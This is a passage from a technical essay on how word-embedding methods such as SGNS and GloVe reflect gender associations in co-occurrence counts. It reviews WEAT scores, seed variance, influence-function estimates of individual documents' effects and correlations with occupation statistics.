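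Since the whole matrix can't fit, the question is which parts of it survive. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer it for a close relative of SGNS. They replace the loss with a polynomial approximation and adjust the weights so that all pairs count equally. The vectors then fit this matrix instead of PMI:

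M(w, c) = [P(w, c) − P(w) × P(c)] / ( ½ × [P(w, c) + P(w) × P(c)] )

| How often the pair occurs, relative to chance | PMI | M |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −∞ | −2 |
| Half as often | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| As often | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Ten times as often | 2.30 | 1.64 |

M is close to PMI for pairs that occur about as often as chance predicts, but it compresses extreme values. For the first target word, the difference between "she" and "he" would be 0.67 with M instead of 0.69 with PMI. For a word that occurs at the chance rate with "he" and never with "she", the difference would be −2, even without a constant added to the counts.

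Training learns the strongest patterns in this matrix one at a time, until it has used all the available dimensions. These patterns are the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. On two billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified model closely matched word2vec in how training progressed, which features it learned and how it scored on benchmarks. Each of the strongest patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic.

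This suggests that an embedding preserves a bias that many related words share but loses variation specific to single cells of the co-occurrence matrix. For example, "nurture" and its rarer synonym "nourish" have different direct scores in Wikipedia. If the two verbs have similar contexts, compression should bring their scores closer together. This could correct noise, or it could give "nourish" a bias it doesn't have in the text, and the embedding alone does not show which.

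### Frequent pairs weigh more

When the vectors cannot fit every pair, the weights in the loss determine which pairs are fit more closely. Landgraf and Bellay show that SGNS weights each pair by the number of times it occurs as a real pair plus the number of times it occurs as a noise pair. For the first target word, this weight is 42 with "she" and 108 with "he". GloVe's weight is (n/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 for higher counts, which gives 0.20 for the 12 pairs with "she", 0.28 for the 18 with "he", and 0.03 for a pair that occurs once. Because "he" is more common than "she" in most corpora, both methods will tend to fit a word's male associations more closely than its female ones.

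GloVe and SGNS weight rare co-occurrences differently. If two very common words co-occur once and two rare words also co-occur once, GloVe gives both pairs the same weight because their counts are equal. SGNS gives much more weight to the common pair. Landgraf and Bellay favour this kind of weighting because a single co-occurrence of two common words is far below what chance predicts, while one of two rare words could easily be luck.

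Pairs that never occur make up 75% to 95% of a co-occurrence matrix, according to Pennington and colleagues. GloVe gives these pairs a weight of zero, so their dot products depend entirely on the two words' co-occurrences with other words. SGNS trains on them as noise pairs. Their ideal dot product is minus infinity, but Levy and colleagues note that a value such as −5 adds almost nothing to the loss. If the third target word, which never occurs with "she", has 30 noise pairs with it, the loss is about 0.2 at −5 and 20.8 at zero. An embedding thus gives a finite score to words whose direct score depends on an arbitrary constant, but the embedding's score comes partly from the counts of other words.

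### The other word2vec variant

Word2vec also includes the continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW), which predicts a word from all its neighbours at once. For the phrase "she worked as a nurse", SGNS trains on "nurse" and "she" as a separate pair. CBOW averages the context vectors of "she", "worked", "as" and "a", and predicts "nurse" from the average. CBOW's loss therefore doesn't split into one term per pair of words, so the derivation for SGNS doesn't apply to it. Freyaldenhoven writes that CBOW "generally admits no closed-form target", meaning that no formula like PMI − log k describes what its dot products should equal.

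Skip-gram and CBOW perform differently in practice. Pennington and colleagues trained both on the same six billion words with the same window, vocabulary and number of dimensions. Skip-gram correctly answered 73.0% of analogy questions about meaning, such as matching capitals to countries, while CBOW answered 63.6%. CBOW was slightly ahead on questions about grammar. CBOW vectors may well contain much the same gender associations as the counts, but the SGNS proof is no reason to expect this. If a bias study reports only that it used "word2vec", readers can't tell whether the proof applies.

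### Cosines between word vectors

Two sets of word vectors can both fit PMI perfectly and still give different WEAT scores. This is because the derivations concern dot products between a word vector and a context vector, while WEAT uses the cosine between two word vectors. For example, if the word vectors for "nurse" and "she" are (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first number in every word vector by 3 and dividing the first number in every context vector by 3 leaves all the dot products between word and context vectors the same, so the fit to PMI is just as good. But the word vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8.

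Levy and Goldberg compressed the shifted PPMI matrix with singular value decomposition and compared two ways of dividing the result into word and context vectors. Both gave the same dot products, but the division that treated word and context vectors alike worked much better on tests of meaning. Levy and Goldberg had no theoretical explanation for the difference.

Another difference lies in which vectors the programs put out. Word2vec users normally keep the word vectors and ignore the context vectors. Pennington and colleagues add the two together. The dot product of two summed vectors has four parts:

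(w₁ + c₁) · (w₂ + c₂) = w₁ · w₂ + c₁ · c₂ + w₁ · c₂ + c₁ · w₂

GloVe usually outputs the sum of each word's word vector and context vector, so the dot product of two output vectors has four terms. The word-word and context-context terms compare the contexts in which the two words appear. The other two terms are word-context products, which the derivations tie to the PMI between the words themselves, as Levy and colleagues point out. A WEAT score from summed GloVe vectors therefore partly reflects how strongly the words are associated with each other directly. word2vec usually outputs only the word vectors, so if the two methods give different scores on the same corpus, this difference in output could be the cause.

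The theory of Karkada, Simon and colleagues partly closes the gap between dot products and cosines. It uses a single vector for each word, and its solution is unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. If M has no negative eigenvalues and the embedding has enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors equals their cell in M. The numerator of the cosine would then be close to the PMI between the two words, but the denominator still contains the lengths of the vectors, which can bring in effects of word frequency.

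With fewer dimensions, the dot product contains only the strongest patterns, and these come from the whole vocabulary. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues show this with the months of the year, whose vectors form a circle in calendar order. When they deleted every sentence in which two months appear together, the circle survived at a moderate number of dimensions, because the seasons affect how months co-occur with many other words. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that the analogy between "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" similarly persists after all such word pairs are removed from the corpus.

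Gender also affects the contexts of many words, so the same mechanism may apply to "nurse" and "she", although neither paper tests occupations. If it does, some of the association in an embedding comes from the text but not from the cells that a direct score uses.

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, examined how such associations are laid out in vectors trained with GloVe, word2vec and FastText, a relative of word2vec that builds word vectors from short strings of letters. For pairs such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman", they subtracted one vector from the other, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main directions among the differences. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%.

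Kresin and colleagues then removed components from the vectors and measured the bias that remained. A word's projection onto a gender direction fell almost to zero once they removed the first component. (They call this projection "direct bias", but it is a property of the embedding, not a score computed directly from counts.) WEAT scores fell more slowly and unevenly, and removing any single component changed them little. The researchers conclude that WEAT associations are spread over many dimensions.

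The first result is unsurprising because the first component is close to a gender direction. A word's WEAT score equals the projection of its vector, scaled to length 1, onto a single direction, which is the average of the scaled vectors in A minus the average of those in B. The second result evidently means that this direction draws on many of the components. These components describe differences between gendered word pairs, not the embedding as a whole, so they are not the patterns in Karkada and colleagues' theory. Still, the second result makes it unlikely that an embedding stores gender associations in one dimension that training either keeps or loses. Changing the number of dimensions could therefore alter a WEAT score gradually, even with the same text and word lists.

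## Agreement on one corpus and the effect of removing documents

If the derivations for SGNS and GloVe apply to bias scores, WEAT should give similar results on a count matrix and on an embedding trained on the same text. Brunet and colleagues checked this on twenty years of newspaper articles. They also removed articles and retrained the embeddings, a more direct test of whether the bias depends on the text.

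### Two corpora and two tests

The larger corpus contains 1,412,846 New York Times articles from January 1987 to June 2007, or about 976 million words. Its GloVe vectors have 200 numbers each. The smaller corpus contains 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, or 17 million words, and its vectors have 75 numbers each. Both embeddings use a context window of eight words. The newspaper embedding scores higher on the analogy test that comes with GloVe, with 54% correct answers against 35% for the Wikipedia embedding.

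Brunet and colleagues used two versions of WEAT. One compares eight science words, such as "physics" and "astronomy", with eight arts words, such as "poetry" and "dance", using male and female words as attributes. The other compares 25 musical instruments with 25 weapons, using pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes. For each corpus, they trained ten embeddings with the same settings but different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the vectors.

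| Corpus | Science and arts | Instruments and weapons |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.14 (± 0.12) | 1.32 (± 0.06) |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 0.96 (± 0.15) | 0.11 (± 0.21) |

The figures are mean effect sizes, with one standard deviation between seeds in brackets. Science is more closely associated with male words than with female words in both corpora. Instruments are clearly more associated with pleasant words than weapons are in the newspaper corpus, but the difference is not significant in Simple English Wikipedia.

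### How closely GloVe agrees with the count matrix

For the newspaper corpus, the researchers generated 2,000 random word sets and ran WEAT on each of them twice, once with the GloVe vectors and once with the rows of the PPMI matrix. The two lists of effect sizes had a squared correlation (r²) of 0.725, which means that a linear fit on the PPMI scores accounts for about 72% of the variation in the GloVe scores. Both lists were computed with the same similarity formula, so the formula can't explain the remaining variation.

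When the researchers replaced the PPMI matrix with word2vec vectors of the same length, vocabulary and window, r² rose from 0.725 to 0.803. The count matrix therefore agrees with GloVe almost as well as another trained embedding does. The word2vec vectors came from CBOW, the variant the PMI derivation doesn't cover, and SGNS might have agreed with GloVe more closely.

Changing the scoring formula on the same vectors seems to change the results about as much as replacing GloVe with a table of counts. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, compared three formulas. One subtracts a word's cosine with a female word from its cosine with a male word. Another projects the word's vector, without first scaling it to length 1, onto the line between the two gendered words. The third counts how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male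 and how many lean female. The correlations between these scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, which gives r² values of 0.70 to 0.85. The comparison with replacing GloVe is rough because these are scores of single words, not WEAT effect sizes.

The r² of 0.725 measures how closely the two methods' scores follow a linear relationship, not whether they find the same amount of bias. If GloVe gave three word sets effect sizes of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 and PPMI gave them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, r² would be 1, even though every GloVe score is twice as large. Multiplying all of one method's scores by a constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change r², so training could strengthen every association without affecting it.

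The correlation is also weak evidence about stereotyped words in particular. Most random word sets have no social meaning, and GloVe and PPMI could agree better or worse on science and gender than on arbitrary words. Even at this level of correlation, the two methods' scores for an individual set can differ quite a lot. With eight words in each target set, chance alone gives random effect sizes a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the 2,000 sets were like that, the typical error in predicting a GloVe score from a PPMI score would be √(1 − 0.725) × 0.5, or about 0.26, which is nearly a quarter of the newspaper's science and arts score.

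### Variation between random seeds

Some of the disagreement is noise from training. In the newspaper corpus, the science and arts score has a standard deviation of 0.124 across seeds. If random word sets have the same seed noise and a total standard deviation of 0.5, noise makes up about 6% of the variance in the scores from one GloVe run. The highest possible r² would then be about 0.94 between GloVe and a noise-free count matrix, and about 0.88 between two equally noisy embeddings.

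Dividing the observed values by these limits gives about 0.77 for PPMI and 0.91 for word2vec. This correction is rough, and it would be smaller if the researchers averaged several runs before comparing the scores. But it suggests that seed noise hides part of the agreement between the two embeddings, and that they share something the PPMI matrix lacks. Compression into a few hundred dimensions is an obvious candidate.

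The random seed has a fairly small effect on the gender scores of most single words. Du and colleagues trained GloVe and SGNS 32 times each on Wikipedia text and on posts from two Reddit forums, then measured how consistent each word's gender score was across runs. On their scale, 1 means perfect consistency and values below 0.5 are poor. Most words scored above 0.6. With SGNS on the Wikipedia text, 0.01% of 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary, so the unreliable scores are concentrated among rare words. The choice between GloVe and SGNS explained 18% of the variation in consistency, while the scoring formula explained only 0.4%.

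A count matrix has no random seed, but its measurements are still uncertain. Hellrich, Kampe and Hahn (2018), in *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies on SVD Word Embedding Stability*, compressed PPMI matrices with singular value decomposition and compared the results with SGNS and GloVe. They ran each method ten times and compared the ten nearest neighbours of 1,000 common words across runs. In the table, 1 means every run gave the same neighbours. The first number in each cell comes from runs on identical text, and the second from runs that each used a different random two thirds of the texts.

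| Method | American texts, 28 million words | News, 550 million words | Wikipedia, 1.7 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed PPMI | 1.00 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.64 |
| SGNS | 0.29 / 0.09 | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| GloVe | 0.81 / 0.33 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.67 / 0.49 |

The compressed PPMI vectors were identical in every run on the same text, but even in the largest corpus, a different sample of texts changed many of the neighbours. Repeating the calculation on the same counts can't measure the uncertainty that comes from which texts are sampled.

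In an earlier study, *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno trained four kinds of embedding 50 times on small corpora, including one year of sports and music articles from the New York Times. The cosines from PPMI varied most in every setting. But their version of PPMI randomly deletes frequent words before counting, and Hellrich and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to this step. The two studies agree that the choice of texts matters. Antoniak and Mimno recommend training on many random samples of the documents and averaging the cosines, especially for small corpora.

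Seeds don't explain every difference between studies either. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, used a Simple English Wikipedia corpus with the same number of articles, words and vocabulary entries as Brunet's, and vectors of the same length. Averaged over ten runs, the baseline effect size was 0.577 for science and arts and 1.04 for instruments and weapons. Brunet and colleagues report 0.957 and 0.108. The gap for instruments and weapons is more than four times the standard deviation between seeds, and McGovern doesn't discuss it. The code or the preparation of the text may have differed. Whatever the reason, results from the small corpus deserve less confidence than those from the newspaper.

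### Estimating the effect of one document

Brunet and colleagues define the differential bias of a document as the effect size with the document in the corpus minus the effect size without it:

differential bias of d = B(corpus) − B(corpus without d)

B can be any bias score, and here it is the WEAT effect size. A positive value means that the document raises the score.

Deleting each document in turn and retraining is not a workable way to measure its effect. The newspaper corpus would require 1.4 million training runs, and the effect of a typical article is far smaller than the difference between two runs with different random seeds. Fixing the seed is impractical because many programs give identical results only when they run on a single processor thread, which is very slow.

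The researchers therefore estimate the effect with influence functions, a method from statistics that predicts how a fitted model would change if its data changed slightly, without refitting it. For GloVe, the calculation has five steps.

1. Subtract the document's co-occurrence counts from the table for the whole corpus. This step is exact, because the corpus table is the sum of the tables of its documents.
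2. Hold the context vectors and offset terms at their trained values, so that only the word vectors can change. The GloVe loss then splits into a separate problem for each word, which depends only on that word's row of counts.
3. Calculate the slope of the loss at the word's trained vector, with the old counts and with the new ones. Training has already minimised the loss for the old counts, so their slope is close to zero. The slope for the new counts shows which way the vector would move.
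4. Divide the change in slope by the curvature of the loss to find out how far the vector would move. In symbols, new vector ≈ old vector − H⁻¹ × (new slope − old slope), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature.
5. Run WEAT on the new vectors and subtract the result from the original effect size.

In a small invented example, each vector is a single number. A word has two contexts, both with the vector 1, an offset of 0 and the same fixed weight. It co-occurs with one 20 times and with the other 5 times. The best word vector is the average of ln 20 and ln 5, or 2.30. Removing a document that contains 5 of the 20 co-occurrences lowers that count to 15 and raises the slope of the loss at 2.30 from 0 to 0.575. The curvature is 4, so the vector moves by −0.575/4 = −0.144, to 2.16, which is exactly the average of ln 15 and ln 5.

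The method is approximate because removing a document slightly changes GloVe's weights, which depend on the counts, while the formula keeps the old curvature. The formula also holds the context vectors and offsets fixed, although retraining the embedding would change them.

Holding them fixed makes the method practical. If all the parameters could vary, H would have about 86 million rows and columns for the newspaper embedding. When only the word vectors can vary, each word has its own 200 by 200 matrix, and the science and arts test needs just 32 of these. But the estimate leaves out any effect that passes through the context vectors. An article that contains none of the 32 test words doesn't change their rows, so its estimated differential bias is exactly zero, even if retraining would show a small effect.

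The same mathematics can rank individual cells of the co-occurrence table by how much they affect the score. It works only for pairs of words that already co-occur, because the logarithm of a zero count is undefined. The method can therefore predict the effect of removing text, but not of adding text in which two words co-occur for the first time.

### The estimates against retraining

To test the estimates, Brunet and colleagues ranked all documents by differential bias, averaged over the ten baseline embeddings. They then removed sets of documents from either end of the ranking and trained five new embeddings without them. The sets contained 10 to 1,000 Wikipedia articles or 100 to 10,000 newspaper articles. The predicted and actual effect sizes had an r² of at least 0.985 for both tests in both corpora.

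These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each comes from only ten sets, and the sets overlap, since the 300 most influential articles include the 100 most influential. The sets also cover a very wide range of effects, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. When a removal reversed the sign of the bias, the method underestimated the size of the change, although it still put the sets in the right order. The test also can't show how accurate the estimate is for an ordinary article, whose effect is too small to measure. Still, the method clearly works for finding groups of influential articles.

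Random removals served as a control. Of 36 random sets, 2 changed the effect size significantly at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce. Of the 40 sets from the ends of the rankings, 38 changed it significantly. Losing text is therefore not enough to change the score, even when the loss is 10,000 newspaper articles. But removing 1,000 selected articles, 0.07% of the newspaper corpus, reversed the sign of the science and arts score, so that science leaned female.

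### Why PPMI finds less influential documents

Since WEAT on the PPMI matrix predicts WEAT on GloVe fairly well, using the PPMI score seems a simpler way to find influential documents. A program can subtract each document's counts from the co-occurrence table, recalculate the score and rank the documents by the change. Brunet and colleagues tried this on Simple English Wikipedia. They removed the top documents in each ranking, retrained GloVe ten times and measured the change in the science and arts score.

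| Articles removed | Ranking by PPMI | Ranking by influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that raise the score most | −4% | −40% |
| 30 that raise the score most | −23% | −57% |
| 100 that raise the score most | −50% | −147% |
| 300 that raise the score most | −67% | −187% |
| 10 that lower the score most | −0.5% | +32% |
| 30 that lower the score most | +20% | +53% |
| 100 that lower the score most | +15% | +79% |
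| 300 that lower the score most | +47% | +84% |

A change of −100% brings the score to zero, and −187% turns the original 0.96 into about −0.83. The influence ranking produces the largest change in every row. Varying only the random seed gives a standard deviation of 16%, so the difference between two averages of ten runs is uncertain by about 7%. The true effect of removing ten documents chosen by PPMI could therefore easily be zero. The 300 documents chosen by PPMI do include articles that affect the score, but not the ones that affect it most.

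This doesn't contradict the r² of 0.725. That correlation compares different word sets, whose scores are far apart. A ranking of documents compares tiny changes in one word set's score, and two measures can have similar values but respond differently to small changes. Suppose the PPMI score is 1.0 and the GloVe score is 1.1. Removing document A lowers the PPMI score by 0.010 and the GloVe score by 0.001, and removing document B does the reverse. The two scores stay close in both cases, but they rank the documents in opposite orders.

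Rare word pairs probably cause many of these mismatches. If "hers" and "telescope" co-occur only once in the corpus, removing the article that contains the pair drops its PPMI from a high value to zero. GloVe gives a pair with a count of one a weight of only 0.03, so the vector for "hers" would barely move. If another pair occurs 60 times and 10 of those occurrences are in one article, removing that article lowers the PPMI by just 0.18. But GloVe gives this pair a weight of 0.68, so the change affects the vectors much more. A PPMI ranking will therefore tend to rank documents with many one-off pairs highly.

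The comparison also favors the influence ranking, which uses GloVe's own loss and the vectors of the trained embedding, because the researchers measured the results in retrained GloVe. The result does not mean that GloVe picks up something missing from the counts. The influence method gets all its information about a document from the same co-occurrence table as PPMI, but it weights the cells as GloVe would.

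### Removing the same articles from word2vec and PPMI

Brunet and colleagues next checked whether articles chosen for their effect on GloVe also affect other methods. For each set of articles, they trained five word2vec (CBOW) embeddings on the newspaper corpus with that set removed. The science and arts effect size was 1.35 with the full corpus and 0.11 without the 10,000 articles that raise the GloVe score most. Removing 0.7% of the articles therefore lowered the effect size by more than 90%, while accuracy on the analogy test did not change significantly.

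The score on the PPMI rows also changed clearly in the expected direction. PPMI and word2vec both responded less than GloVe. Removing 10,000 articles brought the word2vec score close to zero, while removing 1,000 was enough to reverse the GloVe score.

Another bias formula, based on one by Bolukbasi and colleagues, draws an axis from female to male words and measures where other words fall along it. Removing the documents moved the science and arts words along this axis in the expected directions. The axis came from the same male and female words as the WEAT score, so this tests whether the result depends on the formula but not whether it depends on the word lists.

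### The influential articles

The researchers list the 50 newspaper articles with the largest estimated effects on the science and arts score, and most of them make sense. The articles that raise the score include obituaries of male astronomers and "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", which lists almost only men. Those that lower it include interviews with female doctors and scientists, and "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", which is about the gap in pay and recognition.

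The article that lowers the score most is "Hormone Therapy Study Finds Risk for Some". Three more of the top eleven are about research on oestrogen. Judging by their titles, these articles place words for women near words for science because women were the study participants or patients. A co-occurrence count doesn't distinguish this from an article about a woman who runs a laboratory, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the newspaper wrote about many female scientists.

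A few articles have the opposite effect from what their content suggests. For example, a Long Island events guide raises the score even though it mentions an astronomy evening held by a group for women in science. Brunet and colleagues found only two or three articles with no apparent connection to the subject.

Some of the most influential articles contain none of the sixteen science and arts words, only synonyms of them and some of the male or female words. A direct score would not count such an article, but it can still affect the score here by changing the vectors of the gendered words. For example, if "hers" appears near "telescope" in the article, the contexts of "hers" become more like those of "astronomy".

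### Sensitivity to rare words

Many of the influential articles are about astronomy or contain the word "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their respective lists. Brunet and colleagues found that the removals shift rare words the most relative to the other test words, and that the size of the shift correlates closely with the logarithm of the word's frequency (r² = 0.828).

A rare word's vector depends on few documents, so removing some of them can change it greatly. WEAT weights every word equally, so the rarer "hers" counts as much as "she". Removing a few well-chosen documents can therefore change the overall score, and the researchers warn that this leaves WEAT open to manipulation.

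Removing 0.07% of the articles could reverse the newspaper's score partly because the formula gives a few rare words a lot of weight. A score computed directly from summed counts mostly reflects "she" and "her", so it would hardly change. Which documents seem responsible for a bias therefore depends on the formula used to measure it.

### What the removals prove about cause

Removing documents can show that the text causes the bias in the embedding, because it changes the text but not the training settings or the formula. A correlation between GloVe and PPMI can't show this. Removing random documents had almost no effect, while removing selected ones changed the scores in GloVe, word2vec and PPMI. The PPMI result is especially useful because a PPMI matrix involves no training, so it can change only if the text does. These results are strong evidence that the bias in the newspaper embeddings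 depends on what the newspaper printed.

These results don't show how much training adds to the bias in the text. Even if training doubled every association, removing the bias from the text would still remove it from the embedding.

Brunet and colleagues interpret a document's differential bias as the amount of bias it contributes, but these amounts don't behave like shares of a total. In Simple English Wikipedia, removing 300 articles cut the score by 187%, and removing 300 others raised it by 84%. It would therefore also be wrong to conclude that 10,000 articles contain over 90% of the newspaper's bias. A large corpus usually contains articles that affect the score in opposite directions, and a search through all of them can find enough to move it either way. Suppose a corpus has 500 articles about male astronomers and 500 similar ones about female astronomers. Deleting the articles about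 women would create a strong bias, but it would be odd to say that they had been suppressing a bias in the rest of the text.

The search also selected articles for their effect on GloVe in particular. If that effect came only from a quirk of GloVe's training, removing the articles should not have changed the bias measured with word2vec or PPMI. The large drop in word2vec makes that explanation unlikely. But all three comparisons used the same word lists and cosine formula, so a weakness of WEAT, such as its sensitivity to "hers", would affect all three. A stronger test would choose the articles with one set of words and measure the bias with another, or change the text by a rule that doesn't depend on the score.

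### Later studies

McGovern built on the method by reweighting documents instead of deleting them. The program multiplies each document's co-occurrence counts by that document's differential bias and subtracts the result from the table, so documents that raise the bias count for less and those that lower it count for more. The science and arts score fell from 0.577 to 0.461, and the instruments and weapons score from 1.04 to 0.964. Both changes are modest, and smaller than the unexplained gap between the two papers' baselines. McGovern also estimated the new vectors with the influence approximation instead of retraining, so the study doesn't independently confirm Brunet's method.

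Researchers have since applied influence functions to language models. The method assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which large neural networks rarely do. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They removed all sentences with a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction, and retrained the model to confirm that it had learned the property from those sentences. Then they checked whether influence functions could find the sentences in the full corpus.

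On average they could, but the results varied widely. For sentences with words like "himself", at most 30% of the ten top-ranked training sentences had the right construction in the model trained on the most text, while a simple word-matching program found it every time. The share was higher in models trained on less text. For facts that link two names, such as Paris and France, only 19% of the top ten sentences contained both names, and 66% contained just one. A text can be influential without containing the association in question, as with the newspaper articles that lack any science or arts word. But other models may not match the high accuracy that Brunet and colleagues found for GloVe.

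Recent studies have also compared bias in larger systems with co-occurrence counts. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), the co-occurrence of gender and various concepts in a collection of images and captions linearly predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. The figure is not far below the 72% for GloVe and PPMI, although the systems have little in common and the predictor was direct co-occurrence, not cosines between rows. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports a positive correlation between bias in language models and stereotypical co-occurrences in their training text, across several model families and types of bias. Like the r² of 0.725, these results are correlations and do not establish cause.

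*Rewriting History* (2025) avoids the problem of hand-picked documents. Rather than searching for the documents that most affected the score, the researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in every training document that mentioned a stereotyped profession. They then trained language models of two sizes on the edited text and tested them on sentences that fit or contradict the stereotypes. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of sentence shrank for both models, and for both male- and female-stereotyped professions. Bias fell more in the model with one billion parameters, which had been the more biased of the two.

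## Direct co-occurrence and shared contexts as sources of the score

Some of the influential newspaper articles contain no science or arts words. They affect the WEAT score only through shared contexts, which a direct score ignores. Rekabsaz and colleagues computed both kinds of score for occupations in one corpus and checked which came closer to the share of women in each job.

### Occupations in Wikipedia

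The corpus was English Wikipedia as of August 2017. All the methods used a window of five words and a vocabulary of 197,549 words, and the embeddings had 300 dimensions. The attribute words were 28 female words, including "she", "woman" and "stepmother", and 28 male words. The similarity score is WEAT's score for a single word. The direct score replaces each cosine in that formula with the two words' value in the matrix.

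The researchers compared the scores with the share of workers who are women in each of 40 occupations, from US Department of Labor figures, and in each of 96 occupations, from US census data for 2015. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Method | Score | 40 occupations | 96 occupations |
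|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | Direct | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| PMI | Similarity | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| PPMI | Direct | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| PPMI | Similarity | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SGNS | Similarity | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Explicit skip-gram | Direct | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GloVe | Similarity | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Explicit GloVe | Direct | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The two PPMI rows differ only in the formula, and the direct score does better by 0.16 and 0.19. On the 96 occupations, it also does better than the similarity scores from both trained embeddings. On the 40 occupations, only GloVe's similarity score does better than the direct score, and the difference is slight.

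Rekabsaz and colleagues also compressed the PMI and PPMI matrices with singular value decomposition. This could have shown how compression affects the scores, but the printed results for the two compressed matrices are identical in all twelve entries. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since the PMI matrix has negative values and the PPMI matrix has none, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other. Which set is genuine matters because the similarity score's correlation on the 96 occupations, 0.49, is a large improvement on uncompressed PMI but a small one on uncompressed PPMI.

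### Direct scores from trained vectors

Explicit skip-gram uses both the word vectors and the context vectors of a trained SGNS model to rebuild a table of direct associations:

e(w, c) = σ(word vector of w · context vector of c)

The quantity e is the classifier's estimate of the probability that w and c are a real pair. The direct score is the average of e over the female words minus its average over the male words. For the first target word in the earlier examples, a perfectly trained classifier with k = 5 would give 0.29 with "she" and 0.17 with "he", so the score would be 0.12 towards female. Explicit GloVe uses the dot product without σ or the offset terms.

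The rebuilt table has a value for every pair, including pairs that never occur together in the corpus. Compression gives words with similar contexts similar vectors, so if "plumber" and "mechanic" occasionally appear near "herself" but "electrician" never does, the value for "electrician" will still be close to theirs. This smoothing helps because the formula gives all 28 attribute words equal weight, and many occupations rarely or never appear near a word like "stepmother".

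GloVe gives some idea of how much smoothing helps. A direct score from the logarithms of the conditional probabilities P(w | c), before any training, has correlations of 0.38 and 0.40. Explicit GloVe raises these to 0.56 and 0.42, so only the first list shows a clear gain. Some of that gain may come from fixing a flaw in the untrained score. Log probabilities are never positive, so if the program stores a zero for pairs that never occur, those pairs get the highest possible value. In theory, the untrained score should equal the direct PMI score, because the two differ only in the target word's own frequency, which cancels. Direct PMI has much higher correlations of 0.53 and 0.57, which suggests that the untrained score has this flaw or a similar one.

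A 2021 draft of *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* describes the approach of Rekabsaz and colleagues as capturing only first-order associations. The formula does use only the cells for the attribute words, but the value in each cell comes partly from other words with similar contexts. Explicit skip-gram's advantage over PPMI is therefore not evidence for purely direct association, and may even mean that some indirect evidence helps.

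The σ also makes the score depend on the target word's own frequency. If the first target word were half as common but still had 12 pairs with "she" and 18 with "he", its PMI score would stay at 0.69, but its number of noise pairs would halve, which would raise its explicit skip-gram score from 0.12 to 0.16.

### Employment as a standard of comparison

A higher correlation with employment statistics indicates a better score only if the text reflects employment. Wikipedia mostly covers notable people, many of them long dead, so its text may not reflect employment. If women hold most of the jobs in an occupation but Wikipedia mainly covers famous men in it, an accurate measure of the text should associate that occupation with men, which would lower the measure's correlation with the job statistics.

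Comparing scores with job statistics also favours direct scores. When "she" appears near "nurse", it often refers to a nurse, so a direct score roughly reflects the gender of the nurses in the text, which is the same kind of quantity as women's share of nursing jobs. A similarity score reflects how similar the contexts of "nurse" and "she" are, and there is less reason to expect this to match job statistics.

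The samples are small, too. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the direct PPMI score's correlation is about 0.34 to 0.76 on the 40 occupations and 0.50 to 0.74 on the 96. Differences between two scores are less uncertain because both use the same occupations. If the direct and similarity PPMI scores correlate at 0.7, the gap between them is significant on the 96 occupations (p ≈ 0.003) but not on the 40 (p ≈ 0.13). The advantage of GloVe's similarity score on the 40 occupations could easily be chance, and so could the drop in its correlation from 0.60 on one list to 0.39 on the other.

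### The contexts behind a similarity score

Rekabsaz and colleagues blame the weaker results of similarity scores on contexts such as "midwife". To find the most influential contexts, they computed cosines between explicit skip-gram vectors, in which every number belongs to a known context word, and split each occupation's score into one contribution per context word. These are the largest contributions for four of the occupations with the strongest leans:

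| Occupation | Lean | Context words with the largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | Female | midwife, nurse, matron, nursing, Filipina |
| manicurist | Female | businesswoman, nurse, Filipina, seamstress, matron |
| captain | Male | commanded, capt, quartermaster, enlisted, Hugh |
| engineer | Male | Jagmal, surveyor, apprenticed, draughtsman, engineer |

"Commanded" is as gender-neutral as "midwife", and the researchers consider both arguably irrelevant to gender.

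The formula makes "irrelevant" seem too strong. The similarity score of an occupation w can be written as a sum over context words:

score(w) = sum of ê(w, c) × g(c)

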